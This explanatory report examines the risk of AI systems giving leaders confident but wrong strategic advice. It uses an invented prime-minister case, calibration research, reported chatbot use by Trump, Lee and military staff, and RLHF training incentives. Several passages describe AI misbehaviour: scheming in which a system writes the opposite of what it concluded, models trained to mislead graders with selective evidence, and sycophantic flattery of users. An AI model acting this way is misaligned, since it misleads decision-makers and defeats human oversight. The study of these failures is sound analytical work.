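# Flawed strategic advice from AI to decision-makers during the transition to advanced AI

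## What is the risk of flawed strategic advice from AI?

Strategic advice is a recommendation on a high-stakes choice, such as whether to go to war, sign an arms treaty or race a rival to a new technology. The result of such a choice depends on what other actors do and may stay unknown for years. Leaders have long sought this advice from ministers, generals and intelligence analysts, and some now ask AI systems too. The risk is that an AI system with no hidden aim, trying to help, gives a leader advice that is confident and persuasive but wrong. This risk matters most during the transition to advanced AI, when AI goes from assisting people to matching or exceeding them at most intellectual work. Governments and companies will make large decisions quickly then, and may be unable to reverse some of them.

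### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a prime minister reads in an intelligence report that a rival state is building an enormous data centre and has moved forty of its best AI researchers into a closed institute. She asks the AI system her office licenses whether her country should match the rival's programme.

The system returns nine pages within minutes. According to its analysis, there is a 90 percent chance that the rival will have AI able to automate AI research within eighteen months, and a country in second place could never catch up. It recommends tripling public spending on computing and suspending the safety tests that delay new models. Her advisers look for mistakes, but the figures are correct, the sources are real, and the system gives a good reply to every objection they raise.

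The error is in an inference that nobody can check by looking it up. The system treated the data centre, which showed what the rival could do, as evidence of what the rival meant to do. In fact the rival's cabinet was split over whether to race at all, and the rival planned to rent out most of the computing. The prime minister's announcement of her programme settles the cabinet's argument, and the rival begins the crash effort predicted in the nine pages. Both countries now skip tests. Two years later she learns how divided the rival had been, but by then neither government dares to stop first. The prediction looks correct in hindsight because the rival did race.

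The harm happened because a leader asked, the answer was wrong, she trusted it, and the consequences were hard to reverse. Changing any one of these would have prevented it. If she had never asked, she would not have had the system's nine pages to act on (a human adviser might have made the same mistake, but that is a different risk). If the system had said that a data centre fits several explanations and that a private inquiry would be easy, she could have made the inquiry. If she had doubted the answer enough to wait for another source, she might have heard about the split cabinet. And if she had started quietly with a small budget, kept the tests and set a review after six months, the same wrong answer would have wasted some money but done little other harm.

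Written as probabilities, with each factor conditional on the ones before it:

P(harm) = P(leader asks) × P(answer is wrong) × P(leader trusts it) × P(harm is hard to reverse)

Suppose, for illustration, that the four factors are 1/2, 1/5, 1/2 and 1/5. The risk per decision is their product, 1 in 100, and halving any factor halves it. Leaders make many decisions, though, and over 100 of them the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since many offices consult the same few models, so the harms would tend to cluster.

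The factors also tend to rise together. Leaders most want help with hard-to-check questions, where experts cannot quickly or reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. The prime minister's staff could verify the size of the data centre in an afternoon, but they had no comparable way to verify the rival's intentions, and the system was also most likely to be wrong about those intentions.

The system and the staff also couldn't have learned much from earlier cases, because strategy provides poor feedback on whether a judgment was right. A programmer can run code and see it fail within seconds, but the prime minister waited two years for a result. By then, her own decision had changed it.

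She deferred to the AI. Deference means acting on an AI's judgment without being able to check it, and a person can defer while keeping the formal power to decide. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly uses the word for the most extreme form, also called handoff, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The essay also allows for deference on single tasks. A footnote expresses doubt that letting humans keep the ultimate strategic decisions while taking AI advice would notably lower the standard the AI has to meet. The invented case suggests why, since a signature from someone who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one is a weak safeguard.

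### What "90 percent" should mean

Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 statements it makes with 90 percent confidence will prove true. If only 60 do, the adviser is overconfident, and a leader who trusted its stated confidence will face 40 errors after planning for 10.

The well-calibrated adviser is still wrong ten times. A confident error is a wrong answer given with more certainty than the adviser's record on such questions warrants. A single outcome isn't enough to distinguish a confident error from an ordinary wrong answer. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, gives the example of a general who claims a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. The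 usual way to tell is to collect many such claims and count how often they came true, which is difficult when the events are rare and the most important judgments are secret.

Researchers can check whether an AI model's confidence matches its accuracy by using questions with known answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent. Overconfidence grew with difficulty, and on easy questions the models were often underconfident. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34 percent, but the true chance of success was below 10 percent. Across all the lifespan questions, however, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5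 percent, very close to their score of 54.2 percent.

That result did not hold for longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports on 100 programming tasks that newer models attempted and then assessed. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 percent chance of success, but 35 percent of its attempts succeeded. The figures were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. A software user can discover this overconfidence the same day by running tests, but the prime minister had no equivalent test to run.

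### Honest error, scheming, manipulation and misuse

The same nine pages could have had other causes, such as scheming, which is an AI's hidden pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In that case, the system has worked out that the rival is divided but writes the opposite, because a race would serve the system's own goals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, includes dishonesty, concealing capabilities and disabling oversight in its definition of such behaviour.

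The deceit could also come from the model's owner. A company that sells computing might train its model to favour large computing budgets. *Project ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition, warns that very persuasive AI could make people's beliefs depend less on the truth and more on what the system's controllers want them to believe. Redwood Research points out that an AI with good judgment might conclude that its own developer is reckless, which would give the developer a reason to train it not to reach that conclusion.

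The fault can also lie entirely with the leader. Suppose the system's advice had been that the evidence was too thin to act on, but the prime minister had published only the page about the size of the data centre to justify a programme she already wanted. She would have misused good advice, and better advice would not have prevented that. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues more generally that advanced AI aligned with human goals still carries a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

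*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these dangers by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI does, because it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In a mistake, nobody does, because the AI did not know that its output would cause harm. The paper's example of misalignment is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are incorrect but that stand up to human scrutiny. To a prime minister receiving such advice, it would look the same as an honest mistake.

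The line between misalignment and honest error is blurry. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" so broadly that it covers an instinctive bias left by training, so a habit of flattering the user could count as misalignment even without a hidden aim. Whether a system has a hidden aim still matters in practice, because an investigator who looks for one in an honestly mistaken system will find nothing and may then conclude that its advice is safe. Redwood Research's essay also makes this distinction. It mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, so that it can focus on other difficulties, but it still warns of catastrophic strategic errors, such as increasing AI capabilities too fast for alignment work to keep up.

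Honest errors also differ in how easily a careful office could notice them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias squared plus variance. Bias is the tendency to give the same wrong answer every time, and variance is how much the answer changes from one attempt to the next. Across their tests, the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, and the researchers compare such failures to industrial accidents. Variance is easier to catch. If the prime minister's staff had asked the question ten times and received five different recommendations, they would have had reason to doubt the advice, whereas ten identical wrong answers would have looked like confirmation. The study mostly used tasks with known targets, so it doesn't show which kind of error dominates in strategy.

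Flawed advice can have terrible results even when the AI isn't hostile, since the size of the harm depends on the decision and not on the adviser's motives. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how an AI system that is poorly trained, or that officials apply to the wrong kind of problem, could feed bad information into a crisis and cause an escalation that neither side wanted. Forethought argues that because very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power, most of the existential risk from such an AI comes from people who underestimate a danger that turns out to be real. If that is right, an AI adviser that makes an honest mistake about whether a new system is safe could lead people to approve one that is scheming.

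Shah and colleagues are less worried. They expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. This is persuasive for their own example, an AI that overloads a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, but it fits strategic advice less well. Testing requires correct answers to compare against, and strategic questions often lack them. Shah and colleagues also list keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes as a safeguard, but a head of government who asks AI for strategic advice in such a situation has given up that safeguard.

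### Human advisers as the baseline

Human advisers have made the prime minister's mistake without AI. In late 1957, US Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1960. The CIA estimated 100, and had cut that to 36 by early 1960. By the end of that year, the Soviet Union had deployed two. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the analysts had mostly projected how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, and readers mistook this for how many they were likely to deploy. The error was not purely honest, though, because the Air Force gained from high numbers, John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign preferred them, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted to encourage them.

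Iraq is the cleaner example. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was again producing chemical weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, part of an official US inquiry, concluded that "these assessments were all wrong" and found no evidence that political pressure had shaped them. The analysts had begun with a hypothesis that was reasonable given Iraq's history, but they came to presume it was true. When Iraq said that its aluminium tubes were for rockets, which was the best explanation, analysts took the statement for a cover story. Most agencies held the nuclear judgment with only "moderate confidence", but they failed to convey how little evidence supported it, and a war followed that could not be reversed.

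Such lapses are not confined to a few famous cases. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* analyzed over 63,000 probability judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements to which the officials gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time. However, these were quick survey answers rather than finished analysis, and an earlier study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found too little confidence. The officials' results also can't show whether people or language models are better calibrated, because the models that were 79 percent accurate at 88 percent confidence answered different questions.

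A fair way to measure the risk is to compare how a decision turns out with AI advice to how it would have turned out with the advice the leader would otherwise have taken, rather than with perfect advice. Redwood Research proposes judgment competitive with that of top human experts as a reasonable target for AI systems that people defer to, though it acknowledges that those experts disagree strongly with one another. Refusing AI advice can also be a mistake. Forethought argues that excellent and trusted analysis of AI's dangers would greatly reduce them. It also argues that AI has an advantage over human advisers because researchers can control what it has seen and test it repeatedly on questions whose answers it hasn't seen.

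The difference probably varies from question to question, even within one crisis. The WMD Commission describes how, before the Iraq war, daily reports on the same topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. An AI system that traced each report to its origin could have exposed this, and a human could have checked the trace. But a system working from the same reports and history as the analysts might well have started from their presumption that Saddam Hussein was still hiding weapons. If it had argued the point more fluently than they did, the decision could have been harder to question.

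## Do leaders already consult AI on war and policy?

Some presidents, ministers and military staffs put questions to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a few leaders have said so themselves. Public evidence of what they asked and what they did with the answers is much weaker. No published case shows a head of government going to war because of something an AI system wrote.

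### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

In the best-known case, US President Donald Trump asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. The TIME magazine profile *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026) made this public on 1 October 2026, and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reprinted the passage. Musk had come to the Oval Office in December 2025 for what TIME called a "clandestine meeting", and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs. Grok reportedly described Maduro as a repressive dictator with very little public support, and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate if he fell.

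US forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Trump said that day that they had acted "at my direction", according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). TIME reported that celebrations broke out in the streets and that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official who was in the room, and the account of Trump's opinion of Grok comes from unnamed "officials". Nobody has published a transcript. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that TIME printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. TIME is an established magazine and its source was a witness, so the meeting probably happened much as described. But a witness recalling the gist of a chatbot's answer ten months later could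 easily have forgotten its qualifications, such as a warning about what might follow the celebrations.

The account doesn't establish that Grok's answer caused the raid. Trump reportedly asked how people would react, not whether to attack, and his campaign against the boats was already under way. The summary of AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) states that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. Some headlines went further than TIME did. A headline on the technology site TechCrunch said Grok had encouraged Trump to capture Maduro, and Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) put the causal claim as a question. Settling it would require knowing whether Trump would have called off the raid if Grok had predicted riots. The answer may have removed a doubt or confirmed what he already believed.

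Grok's forecast seems to have come true, at least in part, though this is hard to judge. TIME wrote of celebrations in the streets, while two House Democrats who later wrote to Trump mentioned celebrations only among exiled Venezuelans in the United States. Online video is unreliable evidence. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026), from MCAC, a Maryland state centre that shares security information, describes many misleading clips after the raid, including videos of Venezuelans celebrating. Some were AI-generated and others were old footage. The forecast was also vague. Millions of Venezuelans had left the country under Maduro, so it would have been surprising if "many" had not celebrated.

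One success on an easy question is weak evidence about an adviser. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Trump began with even odds that Grok was a good adviser on foreign affairs rather than a poor one. Suppose also that a good adviser would get this question right 95 percent of the time and a poor one 90 percent, since Maduro's unpopularity was no secret. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Grok is a good adviser after one success is

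0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

so the success should have moved Trump from 50 percent to 51. On a harder question, which a good adviser gets right 90 percent of the time and a poor one 60, a single success would move him to 60 percent. He would need about ten in a row, on unrelated questions, to reach 98.

The press coverage of the case also favours Grok, because the public knows about only one forecast from a session in which Trump reportedly asked questions for hours. That forecast came true, and any bad answers have stayed private.

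If the officials TIME cited are right about Trump's conclusion, it will mainly affect later decisions. It became clear within days whether crowds would celebrate, but it may take years to learn who will govern Venezuela afterwards and how other governments will read the precedent. A president would be wrong to trust a chatbot on these harder questions just because it did well on the easier one about crowds.

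### The request for chatbot records

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the report. They began the letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026) by asking whether he had "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok. They cited TIME and TechCrunch, so the letter adds no independent evidence that he had. Raskin and Garcia argued that anything the president or his staff type into a chatbot for official duties, and anything the chatbot outputs, is a presidential record, and that federal law makes such records the property of the United States. They told Trump to preserve them. Cortellessa reported in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026) that they also wanted a briefing by 11 November. AFP reported that the briefing was to cover security safeguards, limits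 on entering classified information and access by third parties.

They complained first that Trump had consulted Grok about Venezuela but had not consulted Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. They also warned that unsecured chatbots could leak secrets, and that whoever controls a chatbot could use it to steer a president. On this last point, they noted that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, and that he had altered Grok after it gave factual answers he disliked. A preserved record of prompts and answers is one of the few things that could help an investigator distinguish such manipulation from unintended error.

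An administration official responded that the White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Reports Democrats Demand Trump Preserve AI Chats* (2026), a summary of TIME's coverage. The statement does not specify whether the White House counts a chatbot session as a required record, and it neither confirms nor denies the session with Grok.

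In September 2026, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump about his own use of AI. He said, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but declined to say how.

### Leaders who describe their own use

That remark comes from *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026), which contrasts Trump with South Korean President Lee Jae Myung. In October 2026, during a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings, Lee publicly shared an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini that supported his position. Opposition politicians criticised him for relying on a chatbot in a legal and constitutional matter. His office replied that he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

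The sourcing here is far better than for Trump, because Lee published the answer himself. The explanation from his office is less convincing, because whether a president may bring investigators into the Cabinet room without compromising them is a matter of interpretation, not a legal fact that an aide can look up, such as the text of a statute. Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, showed this when she asked Gemini too and received a warning that justifying their attendance by the president's supervisory authority could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted. Both politicians could cite the same product against each other. The answers might have differed even if the wording had been the same, since Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that chatbots can give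 different responses to identical questions.

Lee also seems to have used the answer mostly in public argument. A leader who asks an AI system after making up his mind is less vulnerable to bad advice than one who asks before, but he may become more certain of his decision.

Two earlier European cases, both from 2025, drew less attention abroad. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* in August that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat quite often, if only for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should think the opposite. His spokesman said no security-sensitive information went into the tools. In Britain, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and published its findings in March. Kyle had asked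 why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what some scientific terms meant. His department said his use of ChatGPT did not replace the advice he routinely received from officials.

Kyle's case is the best documented, because journalists read what he typed. It is also one of the least alarming. His question about small businesses concerned policy in his own area of responsibility, but a weak answer would have done little harm and his officials could have corrected it. Kristersson described his use more vaguely, but it is potentially more serious. A prime minister can seek a second opinion on any decision, and asking whether to do the opposite is asking for advice.

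US legislators have mentioned smaller uses. Senator Tommy Tuberville told *The Washington Post* in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. Representative Anna Paulina Luna defended her staff's use of AI for drafting after a summary attached to a defence bill amendment turned out to include text generated by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Neither case shows a model recommending how to vote, although a legislator who learns a subject from a chatbot may also absorb what it presents as the sensible options.

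All these cases became known because somebody admitted, leaked or formally requested the facts. Leaders have little reason to disclose that they asked a chatbot about a war, so mild cases are probably over-represented. These cases can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

### Language models in defence ministries

Armed forces have adopted language models more openly than politicians have. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant for about three million military, civilian and contract staff, with a government version of Gemini as its first model. The tasks advertised at the launch were mostly clerical, such as research, formatting documents and summarising policy handbooks, but Google also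 listed risk assessments for operational planning.

The Pentagon announced that month that Grok would follow. Chen (2026) reports in *Trump Used Grok on Maduro Before US Capture Operation* that a government version entered Pentagon networks in January 2026. Dmytro Syzov of the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) writes that the Pentagon's AI chief said in June that the military had used Grok in strikes during the war with Iran. Both accounts are secondary, and neither makes clear what Grok contributed. Fox Charleston carried a report that the US military used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro. That would be separate from Trump's session with Grok, and using a model during an operation is different from asking it whether to launch one.

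Other programmes directly support planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced Thunderforge, a system built by a team led by Scale AI. It combines language models with simulations so that planners can digest information faster, generate several courses of action and test them in AI-run wargames. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first. In April 2025 NATO's military headquarters announced that it had acquired a version of Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield data platform. NATO said the system would let it use language models and other AI for intelligence, targeting and planning, and to speed up decisions.

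Officials usually call all this decision support, a phrase that covers very different amounts of influence. The steps in US joint planning doctrine help to distinguish them. A commander's staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, wargames and compares them, and recommends one, and the commander then approves a plan. A model that summarises reports for the mission analysis is doing staff work that an officer can check against the reports. A model has more influence when it ranks the finished options, because it is then recommending a course of action.

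Thunderforge belongs mostly between those points, where the boundary is least clear. A commander who picks one of three machine-written options makes the formal decision, but may never consider an option the model left out. If the same kind of model writes the options and plays the enemy in wargames, both may have the same blind spot, and an option can look strong because the simulated enemy doesn't make the obvious reply. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, but an announcement that a command has adopted a tool doesn't show how good the tool's options are.

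Some commanders also consult chatbots personally. Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become very close and that he was using AI to improve his decisions as a commander. He gave no example of using it for a combat decision.

The clearest published account of a military near miss involves an analyst using a chatbot, not a commander consulting one. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), cited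 four sources as saying that the military made plans to intercept the ship. While preparations were under way, officials discovered that the analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Raskin and Garcia, who cite the episode in their letter, wrote that an interception could easily have started a war with China.

Having four sources makes this account more credible than one would, but all four are anonymous. If it is right, counting the leaders who use chatbots will understate how much AI advice reaches leaders. The risk formula for the invented prime minister began with the chance that a leader asks a chatbot. Here an analyst asked, and the answer went to more senior people as an ordinary intelligence report, so they had no reason to apply any doubts they had about chatbots. At least somebody could catch this error in time, because people can check a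 ship's cargo, just as they can check the size of the data centre in the invented case.

Raskin and Garcia also cite a Bloomberg investigation into a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children. They quote its finding that the strike was due in part to "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology". They do not specify which technology, so it may have been a targeting system rather than a language model. Choosing a target is a narrower decision than setting strategy, but the reported failure is the same, with people trusting an output they should have checked.

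### Decisions inside AI companies

The heads of AI companies make some of the most important strategic decisions of the transition to advanced AI. They choose when to train a stronger model, how long to test it and whether to slow down if their rivals don't. They also advise governments. TIME (2026) published the transcript of a 28 September 2026 interview in which Trump said he had dined the night before with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for more than two hours and discussed Amodei's views on AI. There is no public evidence that a chief executive has passed on a model's opinion at such a meeting. If one did, the president would take it for a human expert's judgment, much as US commanders took the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship for an analyst's work.

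These executives run companies in which AI already directs part of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate covers research and development, not decisions about whether to release a model or change the company's safety policy. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so a consistent bias in those ratings would shift the result. If the method stayed the same, the rise over six months is stronger evidence than the exact figure.

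Leading research still requires strategic judgment. Someone has to decide which experiment to run next, whether an odd result deserves another week, and when the results of a safety test are convincing enough to stop testing. Each choice is small, and a supervisor can overrule it. But as the volume of AI-led work grows, supervisors will have less time to review each choice and may approve some they haven't properly examined. They would then be deferring to AI in practice, even if no executive had decided to delegate those choices to it.

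Some executives expect AI to take over the chief executive's job too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2025 interview that it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first large company run by an AI chief executive.

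## Why would a helpful AI be confidently wrong?

The behavior of the chatbots that leaders consult comes from training, which usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a model on an enormous body of text to predict how text continues. In post-training, the developer turns that predictor into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process can produce an assistant that is confidently wrong even when everyone involved wants an honest one, partly because the people comparing answers can't check all of them.

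### Graders who cannot check the answer

Graders who compare answers to 17 times 23 will nearly always choose the correct one. But most graders can't tell which answer is right when the question is whether a rival government will honour a treaty. They still have to pick one, and fluency, length and a confident tone will influence their choice.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the score S that an answer receives is its true quality Q plus its appeal A, where appeal is anything that pleases graders without making the answer more correct. Both vary from answer to answer along a normal distribution with an average of zero, and they are independent of each other. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

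E[Q | S = s] = s × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(A))

The fraction is the share of a selected answer's lead over the average score that reflects real quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 percent. If the standard deviation of appeal is 2 instead, the share is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent.

Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. When the share is 80 percent, the winning answer has a score of about 2.8 and a quality of about 2.2. When the share is 20 percent, it has a score of about 5.6 and a quality of about 1.1. Selection still improves the advice in the second case, but only half as much, even though the winning score is twice as high.

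*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives this formula and shows where it is too optimistic. According to the formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality. The researchers tested this by treating one reward model's scores as the true scores and training other models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against an imitation, its score kept climbing, but the true score rose at first and then fell. They attribute this mainly to out-of-distribution answers, meaning answers unlike those on which the imitation was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps.

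More feedback helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a 70-billion-parameter model's judgments as the truth and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would multiply it by only about 1.4. The noise in their experiments was also random, so it tended to cancel out. If most graders shared a liking for confident prose, extra comparisons would only teach the reward model that liking more exactly.

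Evidence from human graders is more contested. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Training with a general-purpose reward model raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 47 to 70 percent. The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

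A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment's set-up. The reward model never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw a version too short to answer about 87 percent of the questions. When the critics supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the original result is weak evidence about ordinary training. It may be more relevant to strategic advice, though it wasn't designed to test this, because a grader judging advice about a rival's secret intentions also lacks the information needed to check it.

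Deliberate training for persuasion produces a similar trade-off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, mostly because the models packed more information into their arguments. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A developer of an honest assistant would not set out to make it persuasive, but ordinary training could push a model some way in the same direction if graders reward answers that convince them.

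### No credit for "I don't know"

Graders' tastes don't explain why a model would invent a date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors partly to pretraining. A model can learn to spell a word from patterns in other words, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday that way. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on such facts after pretraining is at least about the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of all the birthdays wrong.

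A model could avoid these errors by admitting ignorance, but most tests discourage it. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and any chance above zero makes guessing score better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. A developer who wants to rank high on such tests will end up with a model that guesses.

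They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 60 percent sure would lose three points on average by answering.

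The way a test is scored can change which model ranks higher. *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, by two percentage points. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the newer model ranks higher, with −4 points per 100 questions compared with −51 for the older model.

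This argument is strongest for questions with one short, correct answer. A recommendation to build a data centre isn't that kind of answer, but it rests on smaller claims that are, such as the eighteen months in the prime minister's nine pages. Right-or-wrong scoring also ignores how certain an answer sounds, so it doesn't correct a model that expresses 90 percent confidence in a claim that deserves 60. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

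### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the largest recent study of it, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They gave 11 models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions. They then counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

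The models affirmed users' conduct 49 percent more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39 percent of the time, and the models exceeded that by 48 points. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51 percent of cases and people in none, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest actions.

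The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such replies affect readers. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. In the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute, sycophantic replies made them 62 and 43 percent more certain that they were in the right.

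People also preferred the adviser that agreed with them. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, they reported 6 to 9 percent more trust in the sycophantic replies and were 13 percent more willing to come back. They rated both kinds of reply as about equally objective, which suggests they did not recognise the flattery (Fortune, 2026). Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it, but the sycophantic replies affected their judgment just as much.

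None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so some of the gap in certainty may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so the study shows that people became more certain, but not that they became more mistaken. A cabinet decision also differs greatly from a quarrel with a friend, because officials and opponents will give their views too. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an exploratory result that does carry over well to strategy.

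Sycophancy probably comes in part from the comparisons used in RLHF. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training method. In the theory summarised by *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), whether RLHF makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the bias in the comparisons.

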